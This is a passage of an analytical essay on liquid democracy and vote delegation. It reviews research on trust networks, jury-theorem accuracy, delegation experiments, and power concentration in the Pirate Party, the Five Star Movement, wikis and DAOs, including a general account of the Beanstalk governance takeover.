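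When Carla stays away, splitting her vote represents her divided loyalties better, but it makes the result depend on a number she can hardly know exactly. If she had set her trust in Anna at 0.7 instead of 0.8, Boris would have won by 0.52 to 0.48. Some of Carla's and Emma's voting power also reaches Boris, whom neither of them chose.

Cycles cause trouble only when no power can leave them. Two absent owners who trusted nobody but each other would pass their power back and forth forever, and the program might never stop. If one of them gave even a small share of trust to a voter, all their power would eventually reach that voter.

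### How much of the accuracy is built in

Rodriguez and Watkins tested the algorithm on 1,000 artificial networks of 100 citizens each. They drew each citizen's tendency uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and varied the probability of voting from run to run. They compared each result with what all 100 citizens would have decided. As participation fell, an unweighted count of the remaining voters differed more from the full population's view, and weighting the voters by the power that had reached them reduced this error. The test measures only how closely a few voters can match the full population's decision. Rodriguez and Watkins rely on Condorcet's jury theorem for the claim that the full population would decide well.

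The simulated citizens, however, are very good at choosing whom to trust. Rodriguez and Watkins made links between like-minded citizens more likely. They set the strength of each link to 1 minus the difference between the two citizens' tendencies, then scaled each citizen's links to add up to 1. So nobody misjudges a friend or is deceived by a delegate who hides his views. If the links carried no information about opinions, the algorithm would do worse than an ordinary count, because it would give some voters extra weight for no reason.

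In an earlier article, *Societal-Scale Decision Making Using Social Networks*, Rodriguez and Steinbock concede that treating trust as similarity is an oversimplification, since people also trust others for their expertise. They illustrate the method with four people. Two vote, with opinions of 0.9 and 0.5, and two abstain, both with opinions of 0.8. The average of all four opinions is 0.75. A plain average of the voters gives 0.7, and the trust network gives exactly 0.75. But they chose the trust values in this example by hand. With the similarity formula from their simulation, the network gives about 0.71, which removes only a quarter of the plain average's error.

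Random abstention also makes the method look better than it is. When ten out of 100 citizens, chosen at random, vote, their average opinion typically misses the group's by about 0.07. In a country of a million with the same turnout, the typical miss is a hundred times smaller, too small to need an algorithm to correct it. The problem in real electorates is instead that people who stay at home differ from those who vote.

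Li and Pournaras examined this problem with real ballots from the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents had divided points among local projects. They had survey answers from 222 of the voters and treated the less expert half as abstainers. The abstainers' average age was 43, compared with more than 50 for the rest. Without their votes, a free clothes exchange and a boule project would have lost their funding. Li and Pournaras then simulated the abstainers delegating to experts, with a preference for those who resembled them in age, district and politics.

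Delegating to experts who voted by their own preferences did not make up for the missing voters. Li and Pournaras measured how often the result ranked a pair of projects in the same order as full turnout would have. The score was 0.847 when half the voters were missing and 0.825 when they all delegated to these experts. The clothes exchange still went unfunded in 98% of runs, because the experts were older and gave it few points. The score rose to 0.908 when each delegate instead cast the average ballot of the people who had delegated to her, but a real delegate would have to find out what those people wanted.

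Nobody in Aarau actually delegated. If they had, residents who wanted a clothes exchange might have found a delegate who wanted one too. In the twenty other budgeting elections, delegation to experts typically made no difference. Still, Aarau is a better guide than the artificial networks to what happens when people delegate to someone broadly like themselves, who may agree with them about politics in general but disagree about a particular project, such as one for boule.

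That kind of disagreement cannot occur in Rodriguez and Watkins's simulation, where a single number determines each citizen's view on everything. They recognise this limitation and propose separate trust links for separate subjects. Rodriguez works this out in detail in *Social Decision Making with Multi-Relational Networks and Grammar-Based Particle Swarms*. Citizens define the subjects themselves and choose whom to trust on each. They can also mark two subjects as similar, so that trust in someone's judgement on schools partly carries over to universities. This is more realistic, but citizens have to make many more judgements, and somebody again has to decide which subject an issue belongs to.

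### Influence along the chain

The simplest measure of a member's power is her potential weight, the number of votes she would cast if she voted and everyone who had delegated to her, directly or through others, did not. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, compared the potential power of leading delegates in Germany's Pirate Party with the power they actually used.

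Many studies assume that only the person at the end of a chain of delegations will vote. Grossi and Nitsche object that a delegation applies only if the member does not vote, and that a member who has delegated may still vote. They therefore calculate how many votes a member can expect to cast when she does vote. If every other member votes in person with probability p, a vote from d steps away reaches her only if its owner and everyone between them do not vote, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵈ. Her expected weight is 1 for her own vote plus the sum of these probabilities over everyone whose delegations lead to her.

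Applied to the five owners, with Carla delegating only to Anna, the formula gives these results:

| Owner | Potential weight | Expected weight if p = 50% | Expected weight if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| Boris | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Carla | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| David | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Carla has as much influence as Boris, although she is in the middle of a chain and he is at the end of one. A measure based only on endpoints would give Carla no influence.

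Direct delegations count for much more than distant ones. At p = 50%, someone with 10,000 direct delegations can expect to cast 5,001 votes, but someone at the end of a single chain of 10,000 people can expect to cast about two. Grossi and Nitsche conclude that passing votes on contributes little to the concentration of power, and that limiting it could backfire by driving members to delegate directly to celebrities. The arithmetic is correct, though Nitsche has an interest in this conclusion because he helped to develop LiquidFeedback.

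The formula is less reassuring for networks that branch. Suppose two people delegate to a woman, two more delegate to each of them, and so on for ten levels. She could cast up to 2,047 votes. The formula gives an expected 11 votes if p is 50%, but about 800 if p is 10%. Passing votes on is therefore fairly harmless when most members vote anyway, but it can put hundreds of votes in one person's hands when few do, which is when an organisation most needs delegation. Grossi and Nitsche also acknowledge that members are not all equally likely to vote and that more of them vote on important decisions.

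A follow-up paper, *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026), proves that expected weight equals an existing network measure, Random Walk Decay centrality. This measure resembles PageRank, which rates a web page's importance by the links that lead to it. Both are based on an imaginary surfer who moves from link to link and may stop at any point, but Random Walk Decay counts only the first visit to a page, while PageRank counts every visit.

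The difference matters when delegations form a cycle. If two members delegate to each other and each votes half the time, PageRank gives each a weight of 2, as if the other were certain not to vote. Random Walk Decay gives each 1.5. PageRank would also give each member 2 in a cycle of twenty, although more people delegate to each of them, directly or indirectly. Random Walk Decay is quick to compute, so a platform could show its members where influence is building up before they vote.

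In *Propagational Proxy Voting*, Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues (2025) define a similar measure of influence for votes that people can split between proposals and other people. A participant's influence is the voting power she would hold if she passed none of it on, so power that circulates in a cycle is not counted repeatedly. They tried the scheme with 69 students on a city budget.

All these measures describe influence without changing how votes are counted. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (Bersetche, 2022) changes the count by reducing a vote's weight as it travels along a chain of delegations. This helps guarantee a stable outcome in which nobody gains by delegating differently. LiquidFeedback's developers reject any such discount because a member can avoid it by finding out how the expert will vote and casting the same vote directly.

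## Does delegation lead to better decisions?

Condorcet's jury theorem, on which Rodriguez and Watkins rely, is also the main reason to doubt delegation. Under the theorem, a majority is accurate because many people judge the question separately, and each member who delegates removes one of those judgments.

The theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) divides it into two parts. If voters' judgments are statistically independent and each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, the majority becomes more reliable as more people vote, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as their number grows without limit. If each voter's chance is instead below 50%, extra voters make the majority less reliable, and a very large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

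If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one person who is right 70% of the time, the group is right only 70% of the time, even though each voter chose someone better informed. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a technical question misleads most laymen, their majority is right about 2% of the time, and delegating to the same person raises that to 70%.

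The group's accuracy depends heavily on how many separate judgments remain after delegation. If the 101 voters split their votes about equally among five delegates who are each right 70% of the time, the group is right 84% of the time. With eleven such delegates it is right 92% of the time, and with 31 about 99%, which is slightly better than if everybody had voted.

In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much weight each independent voter should have to make the group as accurate as possible. The best weight is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. This comes to 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time and 0.85 for someone who is right 70% of the time, so the expert in the example should have about two votes, not 101. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, show that voters who can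 split their votes among several delegates could arrange them to make the group as accurate as possible, though they would still have to find that arrangement.

### Why sensible choices can do harm

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether any way of delegating is guaranteed to do at least as well as direct voting. They imagine voters in a social network, each with some probability of being right, who delegate only to acquaintances better informed than themselves by at least a fixed margin. This is a generous assumption, since nobody in the model ever trusts a fool. A "mechanism" is a rule that determines how likely each voter is to delegate, and to whom. Its gain is the group's chance of being right with delegation minus its chance under direct voting. They then define three properties:

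- A mechanism has positive gain if, for every large enough number of voters, there is at least one network in which it beats direct voting by some fixed amount.
- It does no harm if the most it can lose to direct voting, on any network, shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows.
- It is local if each voter's choice depends only on whom she knows and which of them are sufficiently better informed. "Delegate to a random better-informed acquaintance" is a local rule. "Delegate only to someone who will not delegate further" is not, because a voter would need to know what other people are going to do.

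They prove that no local mechanism both has positive gain and does no harm. Their simplest example is a star-shaped network. The person in the middle is right 80% of the time, and everyone else knows only this person and is right two-thirds of the time. With enough voters, direct voting is almost certain to produce the right decision, but if everyone delegates to the person in the middle, the group is right 80% of the time, however large it is.

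A cleverer rule might tell voters not to delegate if they know only one better-informed person. But the general proof defeats every such refinement:

1. A mechanism with positive gain must make some voter delegate at least some of the time. Suppose she knows m people, k of whom are sufficiently better informed, and delegates with probability ρ.
2. A local mechanism cannot distinguish her from other voters who also know m people, k of them better informed. So all of these voters delegate with probability ρ.
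3. Now imagine a network with a great many such voters, all of whom know the same k better-informed people.
4. Add a large group of outsiders who always vote for themselves. Give them just enough competence that direct voting is almost certain to succeed, but by so narrow a margin that the remaining independent votes fall short once the others have delegated.
5. If all k popular people are wrong, the whole group is then wrong. When each of them is right with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, no matter how many voters there are.

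The loss may be small. With one popular person who is right 80% of the time, the probability in the last step is 20%, but with three such people it is only 0.8%. The theorem requires only that the loss does not disappear in large electorates. It also concerns the worst case. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out that the result depends on networks in which votes flow to very few final delegates. The result therefore shows that voters cannot rule out harm by choosing their own delegates carefully, whether the popular delegate is a professor, a celebrity or an AI model. It does not show that delegation usually does harm.

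Kahng and colleagues also found a solution, a central program that assigns the delegations and limits how many votes anyone can hold. If no voter is perfectly informed or perfectly misinformed, the program has positive gain and does no harm. However, their proof requires a limit that grows more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters, and for a million voters that square root is only about four. Members can also easily get round the limit, as they can a discount on delegated votes, by copying an expert's vote.

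### Would votes really pile up?

Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) reply to this result in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, arguing that people are unlikely to delegate in the way that causes the damage. (Procaccia is an author of both papers.) They drop the social network, so anybody can delegate to anybody, and treat each choice as partly random. The group then does well if, as it grows, the most powerful delegate's share of votes shrinks towards zero and delegation raises the average competence behind a vote by some fixed amount. They prove that both happen in three models.

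| Model | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Most votes one person is likely to hold among n voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone with the same probability, below 100% | A random person more competent than themselves | A shrinking share of n |
| Confidence-based | The less competent more often | Anyone at random | On the order of log n |
| General continuous | Everyone with the same probability, below 100% | Anyone, but the more competent are likelier choices | On the order of log n |

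In the confidence-based model, power stays spread out. If 60% of people delegate, the average person receives 0.6 direct delegations. Each of those delegators has received another 0.6 on average, and so on, for a total of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5 delegations. Most chains of delegation end quickly, and even the most powerful delegate holds only a tiny share of the votes in a large electorate.

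In these models, fame cannot push a person's share of the delegations far above what their competence would earn, and nobody delegates to someone because others already have. Berinsky and colleagues can add a social network, but only one in which acquaintances are random and hardly anyone knows a very large number of people. They also assume that votes are independent, which they concede is unrealistic.

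In 2022 they tested how people delegate in six experiments with 168 people, in groups of 14 to 50 who already knew one another from places such as classrooms and company workshops. For each topic, such as recognising landmarks or predicting football results, participants chose whether to answer eight yes-or-no questions themselves or name someone in the group to answer for them, before seeing the questions. Participants later answered the questions they had delegated as well, which showed how the group would have done without delegation.

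Participants delegated nearly half the time, and less accurate participants did so more often. According to the fitted curve, someone who was right 43% of the time delegated in about 60% of cases, and someone who was right 88% of the time delegated in about 36%. More competent people attracted more delegations, though the link was weak. Among participants who cast their own votes, about 5% received five or more delegations. The experimenters found concentrated power in only one of 32 cases, although in one experiment more than half the votes went to a single participant.

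This counts in the models' favour, especially because *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) had already set out the theory. But the evidence that groups decided better is weaker than the evidence on how people delegated. A rival team of economists notes that the delegating groups did not give significantly more correct answers than a plain majority vote. A group of 50 colleagues is also a poor guide to a country, where millions of people know the same few names.

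Popularity may be the weakest point of the reply. Li and Pournaras simulated what happens when voters can see how many delegations everyone already has. In their model of Aarau, the leading delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations when voters couldn't see these counts. That share rose to 64% when popularity influenced voters as strongly as the researchers consider plausible, and agreement with the full-turnout result fell by 7%. In a separate model in which delegates could pass votes on, one of 150 voters ended up with nearly all the power. These numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured popularity's influence in a real delegation network, but power has become concentrated in real organisations such as Germany's Pirate Party.

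One proposal is to encrypt all delegations until the count, so that nobody can choose a delegate because others have. But this also prevents voters from noticing that their preferred delegate already holds too many votes. Whether a platform should display delegates' vote totals depends on whether its members avoid powerful delegates or favour them.

### Two experiments with known experts

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, the economists Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) removed the difficulty of finding an expert by telling everyone who the experts were. They prove that some delegation always beats a vote by everyone in this setting, as long as the group has more than one non-expert. But the best amount of delegation is small, and so is the benefit.

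They compared delegation with abstention, a much older way of leaving decisions to better-informed people. Abstaining increases the influence of everyone who still votes, whereas delegating increases only one person's. The table gives the group's theoretical chance of being right when experts are right 70% of the time and everybody else between 50% and 70%.

| Rule | 5 people, 1 expert | 15 people, 3 experts |
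|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Delegation at its best | 73.1%, with about 21% of non-experts delegating | 84.3%, with about 16% delegating |
| Abstention at its best | 72.4%, with about 40% of non-experts abstaining | 84.9%, with about 40% abstaining |

If all four non-experts in the small group delegate, the group is right only 70% of the time, less often than if everyone votes.

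In the first experiment, 300 participants, mainly students in New York, guessed which of two boxes held a prize. A computer sent each of them a message naming a box and giving the probability that the message was right. Non-experts could then vote or use one alternative, which was either delegating to a randomly chosen expert or abstaining, depending on the session and round. They abstained about as often as was optimal, but delegated two to three and a half times as often. In groups of five, even people whose own message was at least 65% reliable delegated in 37% of cases. When the alternative was abstention, such people abstained in only 9% of cases.

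Delegation produced fewer correct decisions than a vote by everyone in three of four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two rules gave the same answer more than 70% of the time, which left few cases to compare. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated 100,000 repeats of the experiment by redrawing participants together with their actual choices, and looked only at the decisions on which the rules disagreed. The vote by everyone was right more often than delegation in 70% of the repeats for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and in one of the experiment's two versions the figure for groups of five was only 55%. Abstention did better than delegation. The vote by everyone was right more often than abstention in only 44% of repeats for groups of five and 31% for groups of fifteen.

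Exact percentages might have encouraged people to delegate, because anyone who reads "55%" next to "70%" is likely to defer. So the second experiment used a task in which nobody knew the odds of being right. In it, 550 people recruited online watched 300 dots for one second and judged whether a small fraction of them was drifting left or right. The experts were the 20% of each group with the best recent scores. Participants again delegated far more often than they abstained. A vote by everyone gave the most correct decisions at every group size. It beat delegation in 87% of simulated repeats for groups of 5, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for groups of 125, though the last figure comes from a single group.

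Participants estimated their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. They thought the experts were right about 70% of the time, when the true figure was 63% on the easier version of the task and 59% on the harder one. Overrating the experts cannot explain why participants delegated more than they abstained, because the gap remained after the researchers controlled for these beliefs. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people considering delegation compare themselves with the expert and forget that others are delegating too, whereas people considering abstention naturally think about who will still vote. This is plausible, but the researchers present it as a conjecture.

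The experiments leave out one of delegation's main attractions, that it saves effort. Participants were given their information, whereas the owner of a flat might need a weekend to understand the heating. Mooers and colleagues found, in an example with three voters, that the time saved can be worth less than the information lost, though this need not hold for every group. The experiments also made delegation easier than it is in practice, because participants were told who the experts were and real voters have to work that out.

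Strnad also prefers abstention, in a form suited to organisations whose members each hold many votes. Members who are unsure cast only some of their votes, which reduces their weight without requiring them to find a delegate. Strnad assumes that voters know exactly how likely they are to be right. In the dots experiment, however, people's recent accuracy did not reliably predict whether they would vote, which suggests that they know this only roughly.

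### Tests on real opinions

Tasks with boxes and dots are very different from political decisions. Li and Pournaras came closer to politics by simulating real voters. In Aarau, delegation to experts slightly lowered agreement with the full-turnout result. This agreement measures how well a result represents the voters, not whether it is correct.

They repeated the test with a survey of 60,000 Americans on 34 policy questions, including guns, abortion and health care. They measured expertise by asking which party controlled each house of Congress. When the less knowledgeable people abstained, the majority among the rest matched the full majority on 33 of the 34 questions. When the abstainers instead delegated to knowledgeable people who voted by their own opinions, the result matched on 32.

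The effect of delegation varied more across the twenty participatory budgeting elections than the typical result suggests. Under a counting rule that spreads funding proportionally, the same kind of delegation changed agreement with the full result by between −14% and +3%, depending on the election. Under the more common rule, which funds the projects with the most points until the money runs out, the range was −28% to +7%.

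Delegation helped more when delegates followed their supporters' preferences. In one version, each delegate's supporters held an internal election, and the delegate voted according to the result. This raised agreement by about 10% in the three elections where abstention had done the most damage. Delegation could improve little where the absent voters resembled everyone else. It therefore seems to help most when absent voters want something different and their delegates know what that is, and it does harm when the delegates themselves want something else.

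All of this evidence comes from quizzes, laboratory games and simulations. None of these researchers checked whether decisions a real organisation made by delegation turned out well.

### Questions without a correct answer

Everything before the tests on real opinions assumes that one option is correct and that all voters want to find it. Berinsky and colleagues defend this assumption for company decisions, where policies can be compared by expected revenue, but accept that other decisions depend on subjective criteria. Strnad cites philosophers who call the existence of correct answers in politics a controversial premise. Whether the boiler will last another winter has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but whether to spend the building's savings on a lift or a playground depends on what the residents want. An engineer who knows more about both may prefer the lift because she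 has no children.

Delegation can still be useful for such questions, but for a different reason. In a model by Green-Armytage that Kahng and colleagues describe, each voter has a position on a line, such as how much to spend, but knows it only imperfectly. If a voter delegates to someone with similar views, this can only bring the vote cast on her behalf closer to what she wants. The group's decision may still move further from what its members want if many delegates err in the same direction.

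The standard for a good delegate also changes here. Under the jury theorem, a delegate has no reason to ask what her supporters think, because another independent judgment helps the group more than a repeat of theirs. The simulated experts left Aarau's clothes exchange unfunded because they wanted it less than the people they represented did, not because they misjudged it. Many real decisions mix both kinds of question, which favours delegating issue by issue. An owner with small children can trust the engineer's judgment on the boiler and still want another parent to cast her vote on the playground.

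## Who holds power in organisations that decide online?

Parties, wikis and blockchain organisations have made real decisions online for years, and their records show in detail who had influence. Sociologists were making predictions about such groups long before the internet. In 1911 Robert Michels argued, mainly from his study of the German Social Democrats, that a few leaders ran Europe's socialist parties, even though the parties preached equality and elected their officers. A large organisation needs people who can manage money, speak in public and negotiate. These people gain skills and contacts that other members lack, most members are glad to leave the work to them, and in time they become very hard to remove. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy". *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) divides it into two testable claims. The first is that a small group comes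 to monopolise positions of authority as an organisation grows, and the second is that this group's interests then drift away from those of the members.

In her early 1970s essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, the American feminist Jo Freeman described women's liberation groups that rejected officers and procedures on principle. She argued that these groups had leaders anyway, usually a circle of friends who talked to one another between meetings. Members had not elected these leaders, so had no way to vote them out. Freeman wanted groups to assign tasks openly, rotate them, and make the people who held them answer to everyone else.

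Michels and Freeman disagree about how much rules can achieve. If Michels is right, a few people will end up ruling even an organisation with excellent voting software. Freeman's view implies that open rules can at least make the leaders visible and removable, and that the danger is in what the rules don't cover.

### The Pirate Party's super-voters

Germany's Pirate Party is the best place to study delegation on its own, because every member started with one vote and nobody could buy more. The party adopted LiquidFeedback in May 2010. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* covers nearly all of the platform's active period, from August 2010 to November 2013. During that time, the platform's 13,836 registered users cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals.

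That is about 77 votes per proposal, or well under 1% of the users who had registered by the end. Turnout was somewhat higher early on, when fewer people had registered. The typical voter cast eight votes, while 54 members cast more than 1,000 each.

Delegations were just as uneven. Most members received none, and only 38 people ever held more than 100. The inequality grew over the years, and fewer pairs of members delegated to each other. A network of small groups of friends was slowly turning into one where ordinary members delegated to a few popular ones, whom the party called super-voters.

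To find out how super-voters used their votes, the researchers distinguished potential power from exercised power. A delegate had potential power in a vote if she held enough votes to decide the result. She exercised that power if the result would have been different without her. Potential power rose roughly in line with the number of delegations, but exercised power rose much more slowly. On average, powerful delegates reversed the result in about one of every three votes they could have decided. Without any delegations, 84.9% of results would have been the same.

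The researchers conclude that super-voters used their power responsibly, and suggest that public voting and the threat of losing delegations kept them in check. This may be so, but people with popular opinions may also attract more delegations, in which case super-voters would side with the majority even without these checks. The researchers see no reason to assume that the behaviour would last.

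Before a delegation, members and their chosen delegates had voted the same way only 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two voters picked at random. Members seem to have chosen delegates mostly for reasons other than shared opinions, which gave the delegates a good deal of freedom.

One effect of this freedom was that proposals kept passing. Members approved about 80% of proposals in their first votes but grew more critical with experience, and veterans approved fewer than half. A proposal typically needed two-thirds of the vote to pass, and approval settled at around 70% once the votes that delegates cast for absent members were included. The researchers call this a stabilising influence, though a member who thought the party was adopting too many bad proposals might have disagreed.

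The platform lost its role for reasons beyond the voting results. Its use grew when the party won 8.9% in Berlin's 2011 election, and again as members prepared proposals for that year's party congress. After the congress, members began to argue about whether super-voters made the system undemocratic, and many stopped logging in. The party had also only ever used LiquidFeedback to survey members and draft proposals. The congress made the binding decisions, and members had to attend in person to vote there. At a congress in May 2013, a motion to create a permanent online assembly narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed. That September the party won only 2.2% in the federal election. It is hard to tell how much of the platform's decline was due to super-voters and how much to the decline of the party.

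### Who writes the question?

Italy's Five Star Movement was much more successful in elections than the Pirates. It won almost a third of the vote in the 2018 general election and entered government. The comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio had founded it in 2009. Members first voted through Grillo's blog and, from 2016, on a platform called Rousseau. An association led by Casaleggio's son Davide ran the platform, and the movement's members of parliament paid for it.

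On big decisions in Italy's Five Star Movement, each member had one vote and could not delegate it, so nobody could collect other members' votes. The leaders' power came from choosing the questions and when to ask them. In 2014 members voted on which group to join in the European Parliament. They could choose Nigel Farage's group, the Conservatives' group or no group, but not the Greens, whom many members preferred. In 2019 they voted on whether prosecutors could pursue the interior minister, Matteo Salvini, for keeping migrants on a ship. The question on the ballot was whether he had acted in the interest of the state, so members who wanted to allow the prosecution had to vote "no". Most voted to protect him, which the movement needed to keep its coalition with his party.

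Members sometimes overruled their leaders. In January 2014 they voted to stop treating illegal immigration as a crime, although both founders had objected. A month later they sent Grillo, against his wishes, to talks with the incoming prime minister, Matteo Renzi. In 2019 they insisted on contesting two regional elections that their leader, Luigi Di Maio, wanted to sit out. But these were exceptions, and members approved all three coalitions the leadership proposed between 2018 and 2021. When members in Genoa chose a mayoral candidate whom Grillo distrusted, he cancelled the result and called a new vote. The candidate went to court, which suspended Grillo's decision.

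The arrangement ended in 2021 in a dispute over several hundred thousand euros that Davide Casaleggio's association claimed the movement owed it. The association still had the list of members, which the movement needed to hold a vote, and Italy's data protection authority had to order it to hand the list over. The movement then hired another provider.

In 2024 the members voted to abolish Grillo's own post as the movement's guarantor. He demanded a second vote and lost that too. The members did limit their founder's power, though they had the support of the movement's new leader, the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte. Much of the movement's history fits Freeman's argument. The rules for counting votes were reasonably clear, but they did not cover who wrote the questions, and nobody had settled who controlled the membership list.

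### Do wikis become oligarchies as they grow?

Two parties cannot show whether growth itself concentrates power. Shaw and Hill tested this on wikis hosted by the company Wikia. They took the largest 1% of its 76,473 wikis, dropped those with damaged records, and analysed every edit to the remaining 683 up to April 2010. The wikis covered subjects from video games to the academic job market.

On a wiki, formal power belongs to administrators, who can delete pages and ban users. A community can appoint as many as it likes at no cost, so nothing technical forces it to keep the group small. Shaw and Hill looked at what happened as the number of contributors grew, allowing for each wiki's age, size and current activity. They found that:

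- growing wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators;
- administrators made more of the edits to pages about rules and policy;
- administrators more often undid the work of experienced contributors, which Shaw and Hill treat as a sign that the two groups wanted different things.

All three results fit Michels's law, but they differ greatly in strength. In the fitted model, doubling the number of contributors reduced the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week by about 14%. It raised the number of edits administrators made to policy pages by only about 2%, and the number of experienced contributors' edits they undid by about 3%. The article gives increases of 3% and 5% for every 1% of growth, but its coefficients, 0.025 and 0.045 on logarithmic scales, imply about a hundredth of that. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that for a typical wiki the two effects on edits amount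 to fractions of an edit per week.

There is fairly good evidence that early leaders keep the formal positions. Seattle Wiki, for instance, appointed no new administrators between late 2005 and 2010, while new contributors kept arriving. The evidence that leaders' interests diverge from members' interests is much weaker, since an administrator who undoes an experienced contributor's edit may be correcting a mistake.

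An entrenched group can still do great damage. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias using the idea of "state capture" from political economy, in which a minority takes over a state's institutions for its own purposes. Nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for most of the 2010s and blocked editors who objected. Readers could see every edit the administrators made, but this was not enough to remove them.

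### How a DAO makes a decision

A DAO keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. The largest DAOs mostly manage financial services, such as lending or exchanging digital currencies. A DAO issues tokens, which people can usually buy and sell, and each token normally carries one vote.

Voting by token prevents Sybil attacks, because someone who spreads 1,000 tokens over ten wallets, or accounts, still has 1,000 votes. To give each person one vote, a DAO would have to find out who owns each wallet. The drawback of voting by token is that anyone with money can buy votes.

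Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, describe how Uniswap, a large exchange for digital tokens, made decisions between 2020 and 2022:

1. A holder activated her tokens by delegating them, either to her own wallet or to somebody else's. Tokens that nobody had activated could not vote.
2. Anyone with an idea posted it on a discussion forum.
3. The idea went through two trial votes, in which it needed 25,000 and then 50,000 tokens in favour.
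4. A binding vote followed on the blockchain. Only somebody who controlled 2.5 million votes, or 0.25% of all tokens, could call it.

If a binding vote passes with a quorum (the minimum number of votes needed for a valid result), a DAO's program typically makes the change itself after a waiting period. No official can refuse to carry it out, which solves part of the enforcement problem for anything the program controls. But the program also carries out mistakes. In 2021 members of Compound, a lending DAO, approved an upgrade with a bug that mistakenly paid out tokens, and the fix had to go through the same slow voting procedure.

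Many DAOs therefore let a small committee pause the system or cancel a decision. Aave, another lender, temporarily closed some of its markets after a security flaw was found in 2023. Such committees can be useful, but they also hold power that does not appear in the voting figures.

### A takeover by vote

Automatic execution makes a hostile takeover unusually quick. Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency, allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out an emergency proposal after one day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to send Beanstalk's reserves to their own wallet. A day later the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a "flash loan", which a borrower receives and repays within a single blockchain transaction. The attacker used it to buy enough voting power to pass the proposal, the program transferred the reserves, and the attacker repaid the loan out of them.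 Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept somewhat less than half of that.

The attacker had followed the voting rules. A company's shareholders could have asked a court to stop such a transfer, but here the vote and the payment happened in the same transaction.

Most attackers are less elaborate. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attacker bought tokens on the open market, gained voting rights immediately and stole the whole treasury. Low turnout makes this cheaper. A DAO called Indexed Finance nearly lost funds to a proposal because hardly anyone was paying attention. A prominent member raised the alarm, and enough people voted against the proposal at the last minute to stop it.

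### How concentrated is the voting power?

The most recent figures, recorded in October 2026, come from *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026). They show how voting power was distributed in DAOs that use Tally, a popular voting platform. The paper includes delegate records for 52 DAOs with tradable tokens. The table gives the median for each measure.

| Measure | Median |
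|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of delegated voting power | 42% |
| Five largest delegates' share | 89% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 98% |
| Delegates needed to reach half of delegated voting power | 2 |
| Wallets voting on recent proposals, as a share of registered delegates | 3.2% |
| Votes cast on recent proposals, as a share of all tokens | 4.3% |

Madhwal and colleagues could calculate how many of the largest delegates it would take to reach the quorum in 38 DAOs. In 24 of them, or about two-thirds, the largest delegate could reach it alone. The proportion was nearly the same among DAOs that had completed a vote in the past year, so dormant organisations do not explain it. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total delegated voting power, so they could decide nothing until more holders activated their tokens.

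A delegate can have enough votes to meet a quorum alone and still lose. Suppose a DAO has issued 1,000 tokens, holders have activated 200 of them, and the quorum is 40 votes. A delegate with 42% of the activated tokens has 84 votes, more than twice the quorum, but she loses if the other 116 are all cast against her. In practice, most of those 116 votes are unlikely to be cast.

The figures also count wallets, not people. One person may control several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher, but large delegates do not necessarily act together.

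These data also allow a rough test of Michels's law. Among 28 DAOs with usable market prices, those with more valuable tokens had more delegates and more token holders, but their voting power was not clearly more or less concentrated. With so few DAOs, only a strong relationship would have been detectable. Still, the number of participants appears to be a poor guide to how widely they share power.

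### Wealth, absence and delegation

These figures combine delegated votes with votes from tokens the holder bought, so they can't be used to judge delegation. In systems like Uniswap's, a holder who activates her own tokens counts as her own delegate, so the largest "delegate" may be a trusted expert with thousands of supporters or a rich investor with none.

Pahari and colleagues come closer to separating the two in a study of 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. They then compared the share held by the ten most powerful wallets with and without delegation. Most of the concentration existed without delegation, which raised the top ten's share by more than five percentage points in only about a fifth of the DAOs. The largest increase was 19.5 points, at Gitcoin. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it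 made almost no difference.

Much of the concentration of voting power comes from token holders not taking part. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register their tokens before voting, and on average only 21% of eligible tokens are registered. Owners keep many of the others on exchanges or in lending programs to trade or earn interest. In 14 DAOs, more tokens are held this way than are registered to vote.

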